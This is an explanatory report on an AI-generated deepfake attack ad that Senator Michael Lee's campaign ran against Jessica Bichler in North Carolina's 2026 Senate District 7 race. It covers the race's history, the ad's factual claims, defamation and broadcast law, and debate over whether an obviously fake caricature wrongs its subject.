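# The AI deepfake ad against Jessica Bichler in North Carolina's 2026 state Senate race

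## The ad, the candidates and the race

In late August 2026 the campaign of Michael Lee, the Republican majority leader of the North Carolina Senate, released an attack ad against his Democratic opponent, Jessica Bichler, who owns a yoga studio in Wilmington. In the ad's AI-generated video, a lifelike copy of Bichler leads a yoga class and then twists into a position no human body could reach, while a narrator calls her "bonkers" and ties her to socialists and to groups that want to defund the police. The campaign told viewers in a joking notice that the clips came from AI. Bichler disputed the claims and objected to Lee making a moving copy of her at all. Lee answered that the video was plainly a caricature and deceived nobody. Bichler won the seat on November 3.

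Most of the worry about AI in elections has been about fakes that people believe, but hardly anyone is likely to have taken this ad's video for real footage. Plenty of people in Wilmington still thought something was wrong with it. It is hard to say exactly what, if anything, was wrong. Some of the complaints would apply equally to a printed leaflet with the same text, while others only make sense if there is something special about the video.

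### Lee, Bichler and District 7

Lee, 57, represented the Wilmington area. According to the biography in NC Chamber's *Senator Michael Lee*, he served in the Senate from 2014 to 2018 and again from 2021, and was elected majority leader in April 2025. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reported that the post made him the third-highest-ranking senator, behind Phil Berger, the president pro tempore (the chamber's leader), and Berger's deputy, Ralph Hise. Lee also co-chaired the committees on education and on the base budget.

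By the autumn of 2026, Lee wanted to lead the Senate. Billman (2026), in *Michael Lee's Two-Front War*, called the Senate leader arguably the state's most powerful lawmaker, but noted that Lee first had to win re-election in a swing district that Democrats repeatedly target. Lee, whose ad made fun of a yoga teacher's stretching, also told Billman that he had been a college cheerleader, had later coached cheerleading, and had done stunts with his wife at their wedding, a history he had long kept quiet.

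Bichler owns Wilmington Yoga. On her fundraising page, ActBlue's *Donate Now to Help Jessica Bichler Flip NC Senate District 7*, she introduces herself as a longtime small business owner who has spent more than a decade looking after the health of local families. She says she decided to run because of her grandmother's stories of being trapped in Nazi-controlled Austria and her own fear that democratic institutions are eroding. The page is campaign copy, so its claims warrant some skepticism, but it shows that she made her business a prominent part of her appeal to voters. Lee's campaign targeted that business in the ad.

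District 7 covers most of New Hanover County, on the coast around Wilmington, but leaves out part of the city's downtown. *Sunday Edition*, a weekly column from the local public radio station WHQR, calls the missing piece a gerrymandered "notch", meaning that the boundary was drawn to favour one party. Watauga Watch (2025), a blog that openly sides with the Democrats, argued that Republicans had drawn Black Democratic voters out of the district, and that this explained why the paediatrician David Hill took only 43.74% of the vote against Lee in 2024. The blog has an obvious interest in that explanation, but Hill's share gives an idea of how much better Bichler had to do to win. In her favour, almost half of the county's voters belong to neither party.

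Both parties had reasons to spend heavily on the Wilmington seat. Republicans won 30 of the Senate's 50 seats in 2024, exactly the three-fifths needed to override a governor's veto, so a net loss of even one seat would leave them short. By winning this one, Democrats could both weaken the majority and remove its floor leader.

The contest had been bitter for about a decade. In 2016 Lee beat the Democrat Andrew Barnhill after a campaign that left both men frustrated, according to WHQR. The state Republican Party paid for the attack ads that year. Lee told the StarNews, a Wilmington newspaper, that he had not authorised them and had asked the party to stop.

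In 2022 Lee and his challenger, Marcia Morgan, spent more than $3 million between them. Morgan's ads accused him of using his office to help clients of his law practice, in particular by securing city approval for a large development called The Avenue. WHQR (2022) reported that Lee asked a court to stop some of the ads and that his lawyers sent cease-and-desist letters to two local television stations. The case ended with Morgan having to admit that one of her ads was "not based in actual fact", according to Carolina Journal's *Defamation lawsuit over controversial political ad in NC Senate race settled*.

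Two years later, Hill sent Lee a cease-and-desist demand over mailers that, as Hill read them, claimed he supported sex-change surgery for children. Craig Schauer, a lawyer for Lee's campaign, replied that Hill had misread the citations. In the letter, which Carolina Journal quoted, Schauer wrote that the mailer cited Hill's blog post only as the source of a different quotation, about parents, and never as proof of Hill's views on surgery. Lee had therefore both made and received this kind of complaint before Bichler made hers, and in 2026 a nearly identical dispute arose over what small print in an ad was supposed to prove.

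### What the ad shows

The ad opens with an AI-generated Bichler leading two other people through basic stretches in a yoga class. The narrator puns on the stretches, saying that some liberals "lean to the left", others "stretch all the way to woke", and the yoga instructor Jessica Bichler is "totally bonkers".

The poses then stop resembling ordinary yoga. One of the fake Bichler's legs curls around her arm (WHQR compared the leg to a swizzle straw), and she sways with an expression that the columnist took to be the campaign's idea of "bonkers". In another shot she strikes a gong. She never speaks, a point Lee later raised in defending the ad.

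While the contortion is on screen, the narrator claims that Bichler has the support of groups that would defund the police, let criminals go free and give free healthcare to illegal immigrants. The narrator also claims that socialists recruited her to run. The ad cites "American Friends Service Committee, 2/26" on screen for the first claim and "Strict Scrutiny, 2/16/26" for the second. These citations are probably too brief for an ordinary viewer to check. WHQR followed up on both and judged the first claim probably false and the second a stretch.

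The ad included a label disclosing that its makers had used AI, though no North Carolina law required one. Lee's campaign wrote the label as part of the comedy: "You guessed it! AI was definitely used to generate these silly video clips." Viewers learn from it how the campaign made the clips and also how seriously to take them. The joking tone fits the contortion well enough, but it fits the two political claims less well. The campaign evidently meant voters to take those claims seriously, since it included citations.

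The Committee to Elect Michael Lee paid for the ad, and Lee acknowledged that he approved it. He therefore could not say, as he could in 2016, that the state party had acted without him.

The campaign had used AI against Bichler before the television ad. She told WHQR that she first noticed it in mailers, where she "honestly wasn't sure the person pictured was supposed to be me". The video struck her as "something else entirely". Hers is the only available account of the mailers, but the difference she describes is believable, because a poor printed likeness is easy to dismiss and isn't obviously a picture of anyone. The columnist thought the video reproduced her much more faithfully than any cartoon or doctored clip could.

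### What a deepfake is

Both Bichler and WHQR called the ad a deepfake. A deepfake is realistic video, images or audio, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. People sometimes use the word only for fakes meant to fool viewers, but people in Wilmington used it in a wider sense that doesn't require this. In that sense, a video of Bichler with a leg wound around her arm is a deepfake because it shows her face, skin and movement realistically, even though what it depicts is absurd.

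Making such a video no longer requires a studio. In one common method, the user gives a video model one or more photographs of a person and a written description of an action. The model is a neural network trained on a very large number of video clips to predict how faces, limbs, clothes and light usually change from one frame to the next. It starts with a clip's worth of random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removes the noise in many small steps. Each step brings the frames closer to both the person in the photographs and the described action, until the noise has become footage of that person moving.

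If the photographs don't show the back of her head or how she gets up from the floor, the model fills in those parts with a plausible guess, which extra photographs generally improve. The process doesn't require the action to be physically possible, so a user can request an impossible pose in the same way as any other. Copying someone's voice is a separate task that normally requires a recording of the person speaking. An ad voiced entirely by a narrator doesn't need this step.

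Earlier political ads had also used AI. In 2024, an AI-generated ad targeted Mark Robinson, then the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina. The WHQR columnist remembers the graphics as horrible but the ad as fairly effective, because it relied on things Robinson had really said. In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the US Senate, posted a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, grinning and repeating "Every day gets better for us". NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) reported that the footage was fabricated but that Schumer had said those words in a remark about the government shutdown.

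The words in the Schumer video are accurate, but its makers put them into fake footage that a viewer could easily take for a real clip. The ad from Lee's campaign attributes no words to Bichler, and no attentive viewer could take its footage for real. If deception is the only thing wrong with deepfakes, the Schumer video is the worse of the two.

By the summer of 2026, AI-generated campaign ads were common. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described attack ads that put candidates in compromising, fictitious situations, some with voluntary labels and some without. Brumfiel's *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (2026) reported that many candidates were using AI to polish their own image as well as to make opponents look bad. Lee's campaign was following a national trend, although people in Wilmington who wrote to WHQR considered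 the tactic new locally.

### From late August to election day

The ad first circulated in the second half of August. The WHQR columnist, writing on September 6, had received a link to it two weeks earlier, around August 23. The Wilmington television station WWAY covered the dispute on August 28 in *N.C. Senate candidates clash over controversial campaign ad* (Alonso, 2026). Much of the wider discussion came in September.

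Bichler responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The exact date is uncertain, but she most likely sent it at the end of August, because the local news site Port City Daily reported her demand for a retraction the week before the WHQR column came out, along with Lee's reply that his team was "looking into it". In the days before the column, Bichler said she had still heard nothing back.

Bichler said her letter dealt with the "completely unfounded claims" about the group that supposedly supported her. Her formal demand therefore concerned the ad's words, which Lee could have published without AI, while her strongest language in interviews was about the pictures. One possible reason is that the law gives a candidate a fairly familiar way to contest a false statement and a much less certain way to contest an insulting picture.

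The two candidates met at a forum in Wilmington on Thursday, September 3. They discussed data centres, transportation, film incentives and interbasin transfers (moving water from one river basin to another), and clashed over the ad (Smelser, 2026, *N.C. Senate candidates Lee, Bichler clash over AI ad*). Data centres and film incentives were connected to the ad.

WHQR's column followed on Sunday, September 6. The columnist had held it for a week because Lee was unavailable and the columnist thought it important to get both candidates on the record. The column contains most of what each candidate has said publicly about the ad.

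Schachtman (2026) reported in *State Senator Michael Lee and Dems agree to denounce ‘vandalism’* that on October 13 Lee called on Bichler and the Democratic Party to denounce a "smear campaign" against him, which he described as false, crude and illegal. The Democrats agreed to condemn posters put up on private property against the owners' wishes, but kept criticizing his record on regulation. The AI ad seems similar in tone to the rest of the race.

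As the vote approached, local reporters differed on AI in the state's campaigns. In *The 5 Scariest Uses of AI in N.C. Politics This Election*, Sheppard (2026) wrote on October 30 that everyone had been worried about convincing fakes of the candidates a few months earlier, but that the AI content North Carolina got was "mostly weird, wild, or ham-handed", which could also describe the yoga video. On November 2, the day before the election, Rothenberger (2026) still reported the earlier concern in *AI-generated political ads raise concerns in North Carolina*, writing that AI makes it harder for voters to tell fact from fiction.

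Bichler beat Lee on November 3. The next day she talked with Smelser about her victory, the ad and her plans for office (*Jessica Bichler discusses Senate District 7 victory, controversial AI ad and priorities*, 2026). Lee lost his seat and, with it, his chance of leading the Senate. The result alone doesn't show how voters judged the ad, because a candidate can win after an attack for many reasons unrelated to it.

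### How people in Wilmington reacted

WHQR's columnist quickly heard from people about the ad. Some were outraged and others amused. Some found it cruel, others silly or stupid, and a few thought it was funny. One listener wrote that the columnist ought to thank Lee for supplying the next week's column. These people had all contacted or talked to a journalist at a public radio station, so their reactions can't be used to estimate how opinion was divided across the district. The columnist guessed that they would all at least agree the ad was harder to ignore than the usual kind.

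People objected to the ad for different reasons. Some told WHQR that Lee was unfairly disparaging a woman, yoga instructor and small business owner. That complaint is about mockery, and would apply even if the campaign had used performers instead of AI. Others dismissed the fuss as trivial because the ad was obvious parody. Many of the people the columnist spoke to, like Bichler herself, also felt that inventing footage of a person was different in kind from choosing an unflattering photograph or taking an awkward remark out of context. The columnist shared the feeling and admitted to first thinking something like "surely this should be illegal", before having second thoughts about free speech.

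Bichler called watching her likeness move around on a screen "disconcerting", and the power to make her body do whatever Lee chose "incredibly creepy". She also said that people of many political leanings had told her the ad was wrong and weird. This may be true, but she was in the middle of a campaign and so was not a neutral source on what people thought of the ad.

She also objected that Lee had deliberately chosen to support the data centres behind AI over the local film community. He could have employed a skilled local crew, she said, but instead "he decided to buy AI slop". ("Slop" is a common insult for cheap AI-generated material.) Film incentives and data centres were both on the agenda at the September forum, so this was an argument about the local economy as much as a comment on the ad. It was separate from her other complaints, since a paid local crew could have filmed an equally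 unkind sketch with an actress playing Bichler. The columnist doubted that Lee's critics would have liked that version any better.

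## The ad's claims about Bichler and the law of defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact, published to others, that damages a person's reputation. Most of the yoga ad falls outside that definition. The contorting figure isn't a report of anything Bichler did (how far parody protects such pictures is a separate matter), and nobody could prove "bonkers" true or false. Two of the narrator's claims could meet it, about who supports Bichler and who recruited her, and Lee's campaign gave a source for each.

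### The claim about her supporters

The first claim is true only if Bichler is supported by groups that want to defund the police, free criminals and give illegal immigrants free healthcare. The narrator says "groups", but the on-screen citation names only one, the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC).

AFSC is a Philadelphia-based nonprofit that Quakers founded more than a century ago. According to WHQR, its goals include abolishing prisons, jails and detention centres and offering migrants legal services and humanitarian relief. The ad's description of the group therefore has some basis. AFSC might well object to the wording, but a hostile summary of a group that wants to abolish prisons could include letting criminals walk free. The free healthcare claim is less accurate, because humanitarian relief is quite different from free healthcare.

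There is much less evidence for the word "supported". When WHQR asked Lee for evidence, he sent a screenshot of what looked like a web search result. It showed AFSC's name above a link to NGP VAN, a data platform that Democratic campaigns use, and a link to Bichler's launch party at Wrightsville Beach Brewery on January 27. The "2/26" in the citation appears to be the date of the search.

Bichler said that the claim was completely false, that she had never heard of AFSC before she saw the ad, and that she suspected a glitch in the search results. If many organisations host their event pages on one platform, a search engine could mistakenly show one organisation's name above another's event. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but it would explain why a Quaker charity seemed to be advertising a candidate's evening event at a brewery.

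The columnist found no other contact between Bichler and AFSC in her promotional material or campaign finance records. AFSC is a type of charity that US tax law bars from endorsing or opposing candidates. That doesn't prove it stayed out of the race, but it makes open support less likely. AFSC's national and state offices didn't respond to repeated enquiries. When asked in two emails for anything further, Lee only sent the screenshot again. WHQR called the claim flimsy at best and probably false, which seems right, since the only evidence for it is the heading on a search result.

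Bichler also told WHQR that she wants to fully fund local law enforcement. She didn't comment on immigration. Her positions don't establish who supports her, but many viewers probably took the claim as a hint about what she believes.

### The claim about socialists

The second citation, "Strict Scrutiny, 2/16/26", refers to a real endorsement. *Strict Scrutiny* is a podcast about the Supreme Court owned by Crooked Media, a progressive company that former aides to Barack Obama founded in 2017. In 2018 the company set up Vote Save America, which backs progressive politicians and campaigns. Vote Save America is now a separate political action committee (PAC), which raises and spends money on elections, but it remains close to Crooked Media.

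In the February 16 episode, co-host Kate Shaw told listeners that Bichler had heard about Vote Save America's candidate recruitment programme on the show, had filled out an online form, and was now running for the state Senate. Shaw asked them to support Bichler. Campaign finance records show that Vote Save America has given Bichler's committee $6,800, the most the law allows.

The word "recruited" is mostly accurate, because Bichler went through what Shaw herself called a recruitment programme. It makes Bichler sound more passive than she was, since she sent in the form. The columnist understood that the Democratic caucus in the state Senate was also involved. The $6,800 is good evidence that Vote Save America backed her, but it has no bearing on whether Vote Save America is socialist.

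WHQR asked Lee whether he was using "socialists" loosely, as some conservatives do for anything left of centre, or claiming a link to the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA). He didn't answer. The columnist thought DSA-style socialists would probably dislike the pragmatic politics of Crooked Media's best-known podcast, and called the claim a bit of a stretch. The sentence would have been roughly accurate, and much less alarming to moderate voters, if it had said "progressives" instead of "socialists".

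### What Bichler would have to prove

To win a defamation case, Bichler would have to show that Lee's campaign published a false statement of fact about her and that it damaged her reputation. Because she was a candidate, she would also have to prove actual malice, meaning that the campaign knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not depend on spite.

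The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 US Supreme Court case that also began with a political advertisement. Supporters of the civil rights movement had bought a full-page ad in the newspaper describing the treatment of protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, and got several details wrong. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award. It reasoned that people who argue about public affairs will inevitably make some mistakes, and if every mistake could cost them a fortune, they would keep quiet even about things that are true but hard to prove. The *Times* could have caught the errors by checking its own files, but the Court treated its failure to do so as carelessness at most, which wasn't enough to make the newspaper liable.

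Four years later, in *St. Amant v. Thompson*, a case about a candidate's televised speech, the Court explained that a speaker is reckless only if they had serious doubts about the statement and published it anyway. Because the test depends on what the speaker actually thought, a sloppy researcher who sincerely trusts a bad source is safer from liability than a careful one who notices the problem and publishes anyway.

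Campaign lawyers sometimes blur the difference between carelessness and reckless disregard. In the *Foushee Cease and Desist Letter* (2026), a lawyer for Nida Allam, a congressional candidate in North Carolina, complained about an ad concerning her financial disclosures. The lawyer wrote that Allam's report was already public, so the committee behind the ad "knew or should have known" that the ad was false and had shown reckless disregard. But "should have known" describes carelessness, and after *Sullivan* a candidate needs evidence that the committee knew the ad was false or at least seriously suspected it.

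Bichler could probably prove that the AFSC claim is false, especially if somebody from AFSC testified. Whether the claim damaged her reputation is more open to dispute. Support from a Quaker charity is not disgraceful, so she would have to rely on how the narrator described it. Actual malice would be the hardest element to prove, because the screenshot, though poor evidence that AFSC supports Bichler, is fairly good evidence that somebody on Lee's team thought it did.

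However, the Court accepted in *St. Amant* that speakers who had obvious reasons to doubt their source can't protect themselves just by swearing they believed it. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a candidate for judge won against a newspaper whose staff had avoided a key witness and had not listened to a relevant tape. A search result that lists a candidate's launch party under a charity's name looks odd, and clicking on it would probably have cleared up the confusion. If someone on Lee's team noticed the mismatch and decided not to click, Bichler might have a case, but she would normally have to sue before she could see emails that could show this.

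The claim about socialists would probably fail earlier, because courts tend to treat loose political labels as opinion. In *Buckley v. Littell* (1976), a federal appeals court held that calling the columnist William F. Buckley a "fascist" was too imprecise to count as a false statement of fact. The judges contrasted such labels with a claim that someone belongs to a particular party, which a court can check. Lee did not tell WHQR whether he meant the DSA. Saying that he did would have turned a vague label into something much closer to a checkable claim.

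Defamation law therefore gives Bichler little help with either statement. Lee is protected on the AFSC claim because his campaign may have believed it, and on the claim about socialists because the word "socialist" has no fixed meaning. Neither defence would show that the ad was accurate or that it didn't mislead voters.

### The demand for a retraction

Bichler began by sending a cease-and-desist letter. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, refers readers to a Port City Daily report of August 26, so she must have sent it within days of the ad starting to circulate. That report linked the letter to information in Lee's mailers as well as to the AI ad. A cease-and-desist letter is a demand, usually backed by a threat to sue, but it has no legal force of its own and the recipient can ignore it.

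Lee's only known response to the letter about the AFSC claim was that his team was looking into it. Writing on October 2, Walker listed the letter among the season's legal threats and mentioned no retraction or lawsuit.

Lee's silence proves very little in law, even if it looks like an admission. Sullivan had also demanded a retraction. The *Times* wrote back that it was puzzled about how the ad reflected on him and asked him to explain, but he sued instead of replying. The Supreme Court held that the newspaper's failure to retract didn't show actual malice, partly because it had not finally refused. "Looking into it" isn't a final refusal either, and the Court left open whether even a final refusal could count as evidence of actual malice.

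Timing also matters, because the question is what the campaign believed when it published the claim. A letter that arrives afterwards can't show that. It has more bearing on later broadcasts, when the campaign knows the claim is disputed. Even then, knowing that an opponent denies a claim is different from knowing that it is false, since candidates deny most of what attack ads say about them. A letter with checkable evidence is harder to dismiss than a bare denial.

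A lawyer for an Alabama state representative named Pettus made a stronger version of the argument in a dispute that Yellowhammer News covered in *‘This is not a request’*. The lawyer wrote that a PAC was now acting with actual malice because it had kept running its claims after the Speaker of the state House publicly repudiated them. A denial from someone other than the target carries more weight, although a court would still ask whether the PAC believed the denial. The equivalent for Bichler would have been a statement from AFSC that it had never supported her, but AFSC wasn't answering WHQR.

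Other candidates have dismissed these letters just as easily. Lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for Congress in Wisconsin, wrote to her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, about AI videos. In one, a fake Cooke says she wants to profit from corruption and give illegal immigrants free healthcare. Cooke's complaint is stronger on its face than Bichler's because the video shows her saying things she never said. Walker reported that Van Orden responded with an AI-generated duck in a DSA T-shirt yelling "cease and desist".

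### Whether a television station could refuse the ad

A candidate who can't persuade an opponent to withdraw an ad can ask stations to stop airing it, but they may have no choice. Section 315 of the federal Communications Act of 1934 gives stations "no power of censorship" over material that a candidate broadcasts. If a station sells time to one candidate, it must offer equal opportunities to the others in the race, and it can't reject or edit what any of them says for being false or nasty.

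In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a station can't be liable for defamation in a candidate's speech that the law forbids it to censor. Anyone who claims to have been defamed has to sue the candidate instead. The case began after a Senate candidate in North Dakota accused his opponents on air of conspiring with a farmers' organisation to set up a communist state there, and the organisation sued the station.

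The protection applies only to a candidate's "use" of a station. Broadly, the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the rule, counts any favourable appearance in which the audience can identify the candidate's voice or picture. A few seconds at the end of an ad can be enough, but paying for the ad without appearing in it is not. The AI-generated Bichler doesn't make the ad a "use" by her, because the appearance is unfavourable.

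It is unclear whether the ad was a "use" by Lee. His committee paid for it and he approved it, but WHQR's description doesn't mention his face or voice. The federal rule that candidates must state their approval in their own television ads doesn't apply to state Senate races. If Lee did appear, even briefly, the stations that sold him time couldn't have refused the ad or cut the AFSC claim from it. They could only have declined to sell time to every candidate in the race, including Bichler, since federal law guarantees access only to federal candidates. If Lee didn't appear, the stations could have refused the ad and had no immunity if they ran it.

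Outside groups never get this protection for their own messages, so stations have more reason to heed complaints about their ads. In September 2026, lawyers for Victoria Spartz, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, demanded that Indianapolis stations drop an ad by Commonsense Hoosiers PAC. Larry (2026) reported in *Spartz demands TV stations stop airing PAC ad about stock transactions* that she accused the PAC of falsely portraying her as profiting from stock trading while in office. Those stations could refuse the ad, and had to consider that Spartz might sue them as well as the PAC. Section 315 does not apply to mailers or websites, so it did not protect the leaflets in which Bichler first noticed the AI pictures.

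### The Morgan and Hill disputes

In 2022, Lee was himself the target of an ad by Marcia Morgan, which accused him of using his office to win permits for developers against the advice of city planners. Lee and his law firm sued on October 3, five weeks before the election. According to Carolina Journal, they alleged that the ad falsely accused Lee of felonies, at least by implication, and attacked him and the firm in their profession.

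The background to Morgan's ad was partly true. WHQR reported in *Sen. Michael Lee files suit against Marcia Morgan to block campaign ads* that city staff had raised concerns about The Avenue, the development in question, including its effect on traffic. But Wilmington's Democratic mayor, Bill Saffo, had categorically denied that Lee used his office to influence the city's decision. Lee's campaign said Saffo did so when an earlier opponent made the same accusation. Unlike Bichler, Lee had a public denial from someone who was in a position to know and had no partisan reason to help him.

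Even so, Judge Phyllis Gorham refused within days to order the ad off the air, while allowing the lawsuit to continue. American judges very rarely block speech before a trial has found it unlawful, and they are especially reluctant to do so just before an election. The ad stopped anyway; Morgan's lawyer told Gorham that Morgan would drop it that same day, according to Opeka's *Judge rejects New Hanover senator's bid to remove TV ads*. In public, Morgan called Lee's request a political stunt and stood by her facts. Lee complained of a "lie and buy airtime" scheme in a statement that WWAY quoted in *Michael Lee, Marcia Morgan respond to judge's decision*.

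Lee won the election by just over 1,700 votes. He and Morgan settled in September 2023, almost a year after he sued and about ten months after the vote. Along with her admission, Morgan said she had followed guidance from the Senate Democratic caucus's staff and consultants, as WHQR reported in *State Senate candidates settle defamation suit* (2023). Lee said he also recovered the costs of the lawsuit. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Morgan had acted with actual malice.

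David Hill got a much faster answer in 2024. On a Tuesday in August, his lawyer wrote to demand that Lee's campaign and a Republican fund withdraw the mailers' claim about surgery for children. The lawyer also objected to a television ad that called Hill a "quack liberal", warning that a false attack on someone's professional standing makes damages more likely. Lee's lawyer, Craig Schauer, rejected all of it that Thursday, saying that "quack" described Hill's views rather than Hill himself.

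Like the AFSC citation, Schauer's evidence for the surgery claim was thin. He relied on the American Academy of Pediatrics' policy and two episodes of a podcast that Hill co-hosted. WHQR checked this evidence for *Attorneys for state senate candidates Hill and Lee spar over attack ads* (2024) and found that Hill had often defended gender-affirming care for minors but didn't appear to have discussed surgery specifically. A guest on one episode had said that the guidelines don't recommend surgery for minors. Hill could have cleared the matter up by stating his position, but he declined. Carolina Journal reported that Schauer wrote that the campaign would keep making the claim until Hill publicly declared that doctors should not perform such operations on minors.

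Three disputes in one district are not much to generalise from, but Morgan's ad ended within days of Lee's lawsuit, perhaps because being sued is expensive and frightening even when the judge declines to act. The admission that would have interested voters came long after the election. Hill's and Bichler's letters cost little to send, but neither is known to have won a retraction. Bichler had about ten weeks between the ad's appearance and election day, and a lawsuit that took as long as Lee's would have ended in the summer of 2027. North Carolina allows a year to sue for defamation, so she could still bring a case after election day.

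## Caricature or deception

Bichler's letter dealt with the ad's words. When WHQR asked Lee whether an ad like his could ever go too far, he mostly defended its pictures. He wrote that there is a line, that "the line is deception", and that it doesn't matter whether anyone used a computer. His defence comes down to this:

1. What is wrong with a deepfake is that it makes voters believe a real person said or did something they never said or did.
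2. Nobody could believe that the scene in this ad really happened.
3. So the ad did nothing wrong of that kind.

Lee's argument works only if the first premise means that deception is the only thing that can be wrong with a deepfake. If deepfakes can also be wrong in other ways, he has shown only that the ad wasn't deceptive, and people in Wilmington could still object to it on those other grounds.

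### Are the premises true?

Like Lee, the technology policy researcher Scott Brennen thinks the deception matters more than the tool. He told NPR that lawmakers who worry about deceptive content should treat AI, Photoshop and hired actors alike (Jackson, 2026). If a campaign filmed a convincing lookalike taking a bribe, voters would form the same false belief as they would from an AI-generated video, and the candidate would be wronged just as badly.

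Still, a deepfake can wrong someone without fooling anyone. A sexually explicit fake of a candidate would wrong her even if every frame carried a label and no viewer believed it. Lee's ad is nothing like that, but Bichler's objection that Lee used her likeness without her consent doesn't depend on deception either, so pointing out that nobody was fooled doesn't answer it.

The second premise is stronger. Lee argued that no human body can twist like the one in the ad and that the fake Bichler never speaks, and the WHQR columnist agreed that hardly anyone would have thought the video was real. The claim is weakest for the ordinary stretches at the start, which someone glancing at the television could easily take for genuine footage of Bichler at work. But that mistake would not give the viewer a false idea of her. The unflattering part is the contortion, which nobody could mistake for a real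 pose.

Lee's word for the image, "caricature", fits only partly. Cartoonists usually exaggerate a person's features, so the drawing itself shows that it is a joke. Lee's campaign copied Bichler's appearance closely but distorted what her body does. Apart from the joking label, the only sign that the footage is fake is the pose. The campaign could have used the same software to make her stagger or scream at a student, and nothing about her face or the lighting would have shown viewers that it was fake. Lee's second premise is true of this ad because of the pose his campaign chose.

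### Objections to the defence

One objection is that footage can affect people who know it is fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that someone who sees a public figure doing something bad may still feel negatively about that figure after recognising the footage as synthetic. A voter who knows that Bichler never wrapped a leg around her arm might still have a vague sense when voting that she is unhinged.

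Lee could reply that attack ads have always worked like this. Campaigns show opponents in greyscale with ominous music, and nobody considers that lying. Such ads give voters a feeling rather than a false belief about an event. This seems a good answer to the charge of deception, since otherwise nearly every hostile cartoon would be deceptive too. But it doesn't show that realistic video is as harmless as a cartoon, which experiments on persuasion would have to test. It is also less reassuring when the fake action could really have happened, because a viewer may remember the scene weeks later and forget that it came from an AI ad.

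Another objection is that viewers can believe a false claim even when the picture presenting it is obviously fake. In Alabama's Republican runoff for lieutenant governor, Wes Allen's campaign made an ad in which an AI-generated raccoon says it is the pet of his opponent, John Wahl. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), the raccoon also accuses Wahl of using a fake ID to cheat in elections and of refusing to vote for Trump. Some viewers may well believe these accusations even though they know the talking raccoon isn't real.

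Some people make comic ads to get viewers to lower their guard. Todd Stiefel, a Democratic donor, founded Americans for Prosparody, the political action committee behind a 2024 AI ad against Mark Robinson. He told the Washington Examiner (*Mark Robinson faces novel attack from parody group backing AI satire ads*) that people "let their guard down with humor" and then listen to the content. Stiefel maintained that his content was true, but the method would work equally well for false content.

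Lee's ad has the same structure. While viewers watch the contortion, the narrator tells them that groups wanting to defund the police support Bichler, which is probably false. That claim would be just as false on a leaflet, so the objection doesn't count against the deepfake. It does count against Lee's statement that "this ad does not deceive anyone". He had good grounds to say that about the pictures, but the narration is part of the ad too, and anyone who believed the claim about her supporters was probably deceived.

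WHQR's columnist raised a third worry, that if voters accept an obvious fake, campaigns may find it easier to try a less obvious one. There is some evidence that campaigns reason this way. When Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, released a fake video of Democratic senator Jon Ossoff in November 2025, his campaign noted that the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) and the White House had also made AI videos, according to AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown* (2025). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Dale in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that once one campaign demonstrates a tactic, others copy it so as not to fall behind.

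Lee can answer that his test allows campaigns to mock but not to fool people. He can also point out that the convincing fakes of Schumer, Ossoff and the Texas Democrat James Talarico all came out months before the yoga ad, so the ad can't have led to them. It could have made such ads more acceptable within North Carolina, but nobody has produced evidence of that. The weakness in his answer is that campaigns apply the test to themselves, and they can nearly always call a questionable fake a joke. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate missing labels on an AI ad from a Republican candidate for governor, who replied that the ad was satire.

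Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios that he worries less about people being duped than about politicians dismissing real footage as fake. The public seems open to such denials. *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* (Bitzer, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey by Catawba College and YouGov in which 74% of Americans said they would worry that a realistic video of a candidate making a controversial statement could be fake. Lee's ad probably adds little to this worry, since an impossible pose gives nobody a reason to doubt ordinary footage.

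### Hustler v. Falwell

Long before deepfakes existed, American courts had to deal with an insult that no one was likely to believe. In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a parody of ads for the liqueur Campari. In the real ads, celebrities talked about their "first time", which turned out to mean their first taste of the drink. *Hustler*'s editors copied the layout, added the name and picture of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, and made up an interview in which he says his first time was with his mother, in an outhouse, while drunk. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously".

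Falwell sued for libel (defamation in print), invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. To win the distress claim under Virginia law, he had to show that the magazine had intentionally or recklessly caused him severe distress through conduct that offended accepted standards of decency. The judge dismissed the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim, finding that nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts or events. But it awarded him $200,000 for his distress, half as compensation and half as punishment.

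In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. Falwell had argued that the magazine should pay because it meant to hurt him and did so outrageously. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered in the Court's opinion that cartoonists often mean to hurt, and that they would owe damages too if intent were enough. He cited Thomas Nast's drawings of the corrupt New York politician William "Boss" Tweed in the years after the Civil War, which were a sustained personal attack, and said American politics would have been poorer without them.

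Rehnquist called *Hustler*'s page a "rather poor relation" of such cartoons and accepted that public debate would probably lose little if courts could separate the two on principle. But he doubted that any principle could do it, and he was sure that "outrageousness" couldn't, because it would let jurors punish whatever offended their tastes. The Court therefore held that public figures can't win damages for the distress such a caricature causes them unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but thought actual malice had little to do with the case, since the jury had found no assertion of fact.

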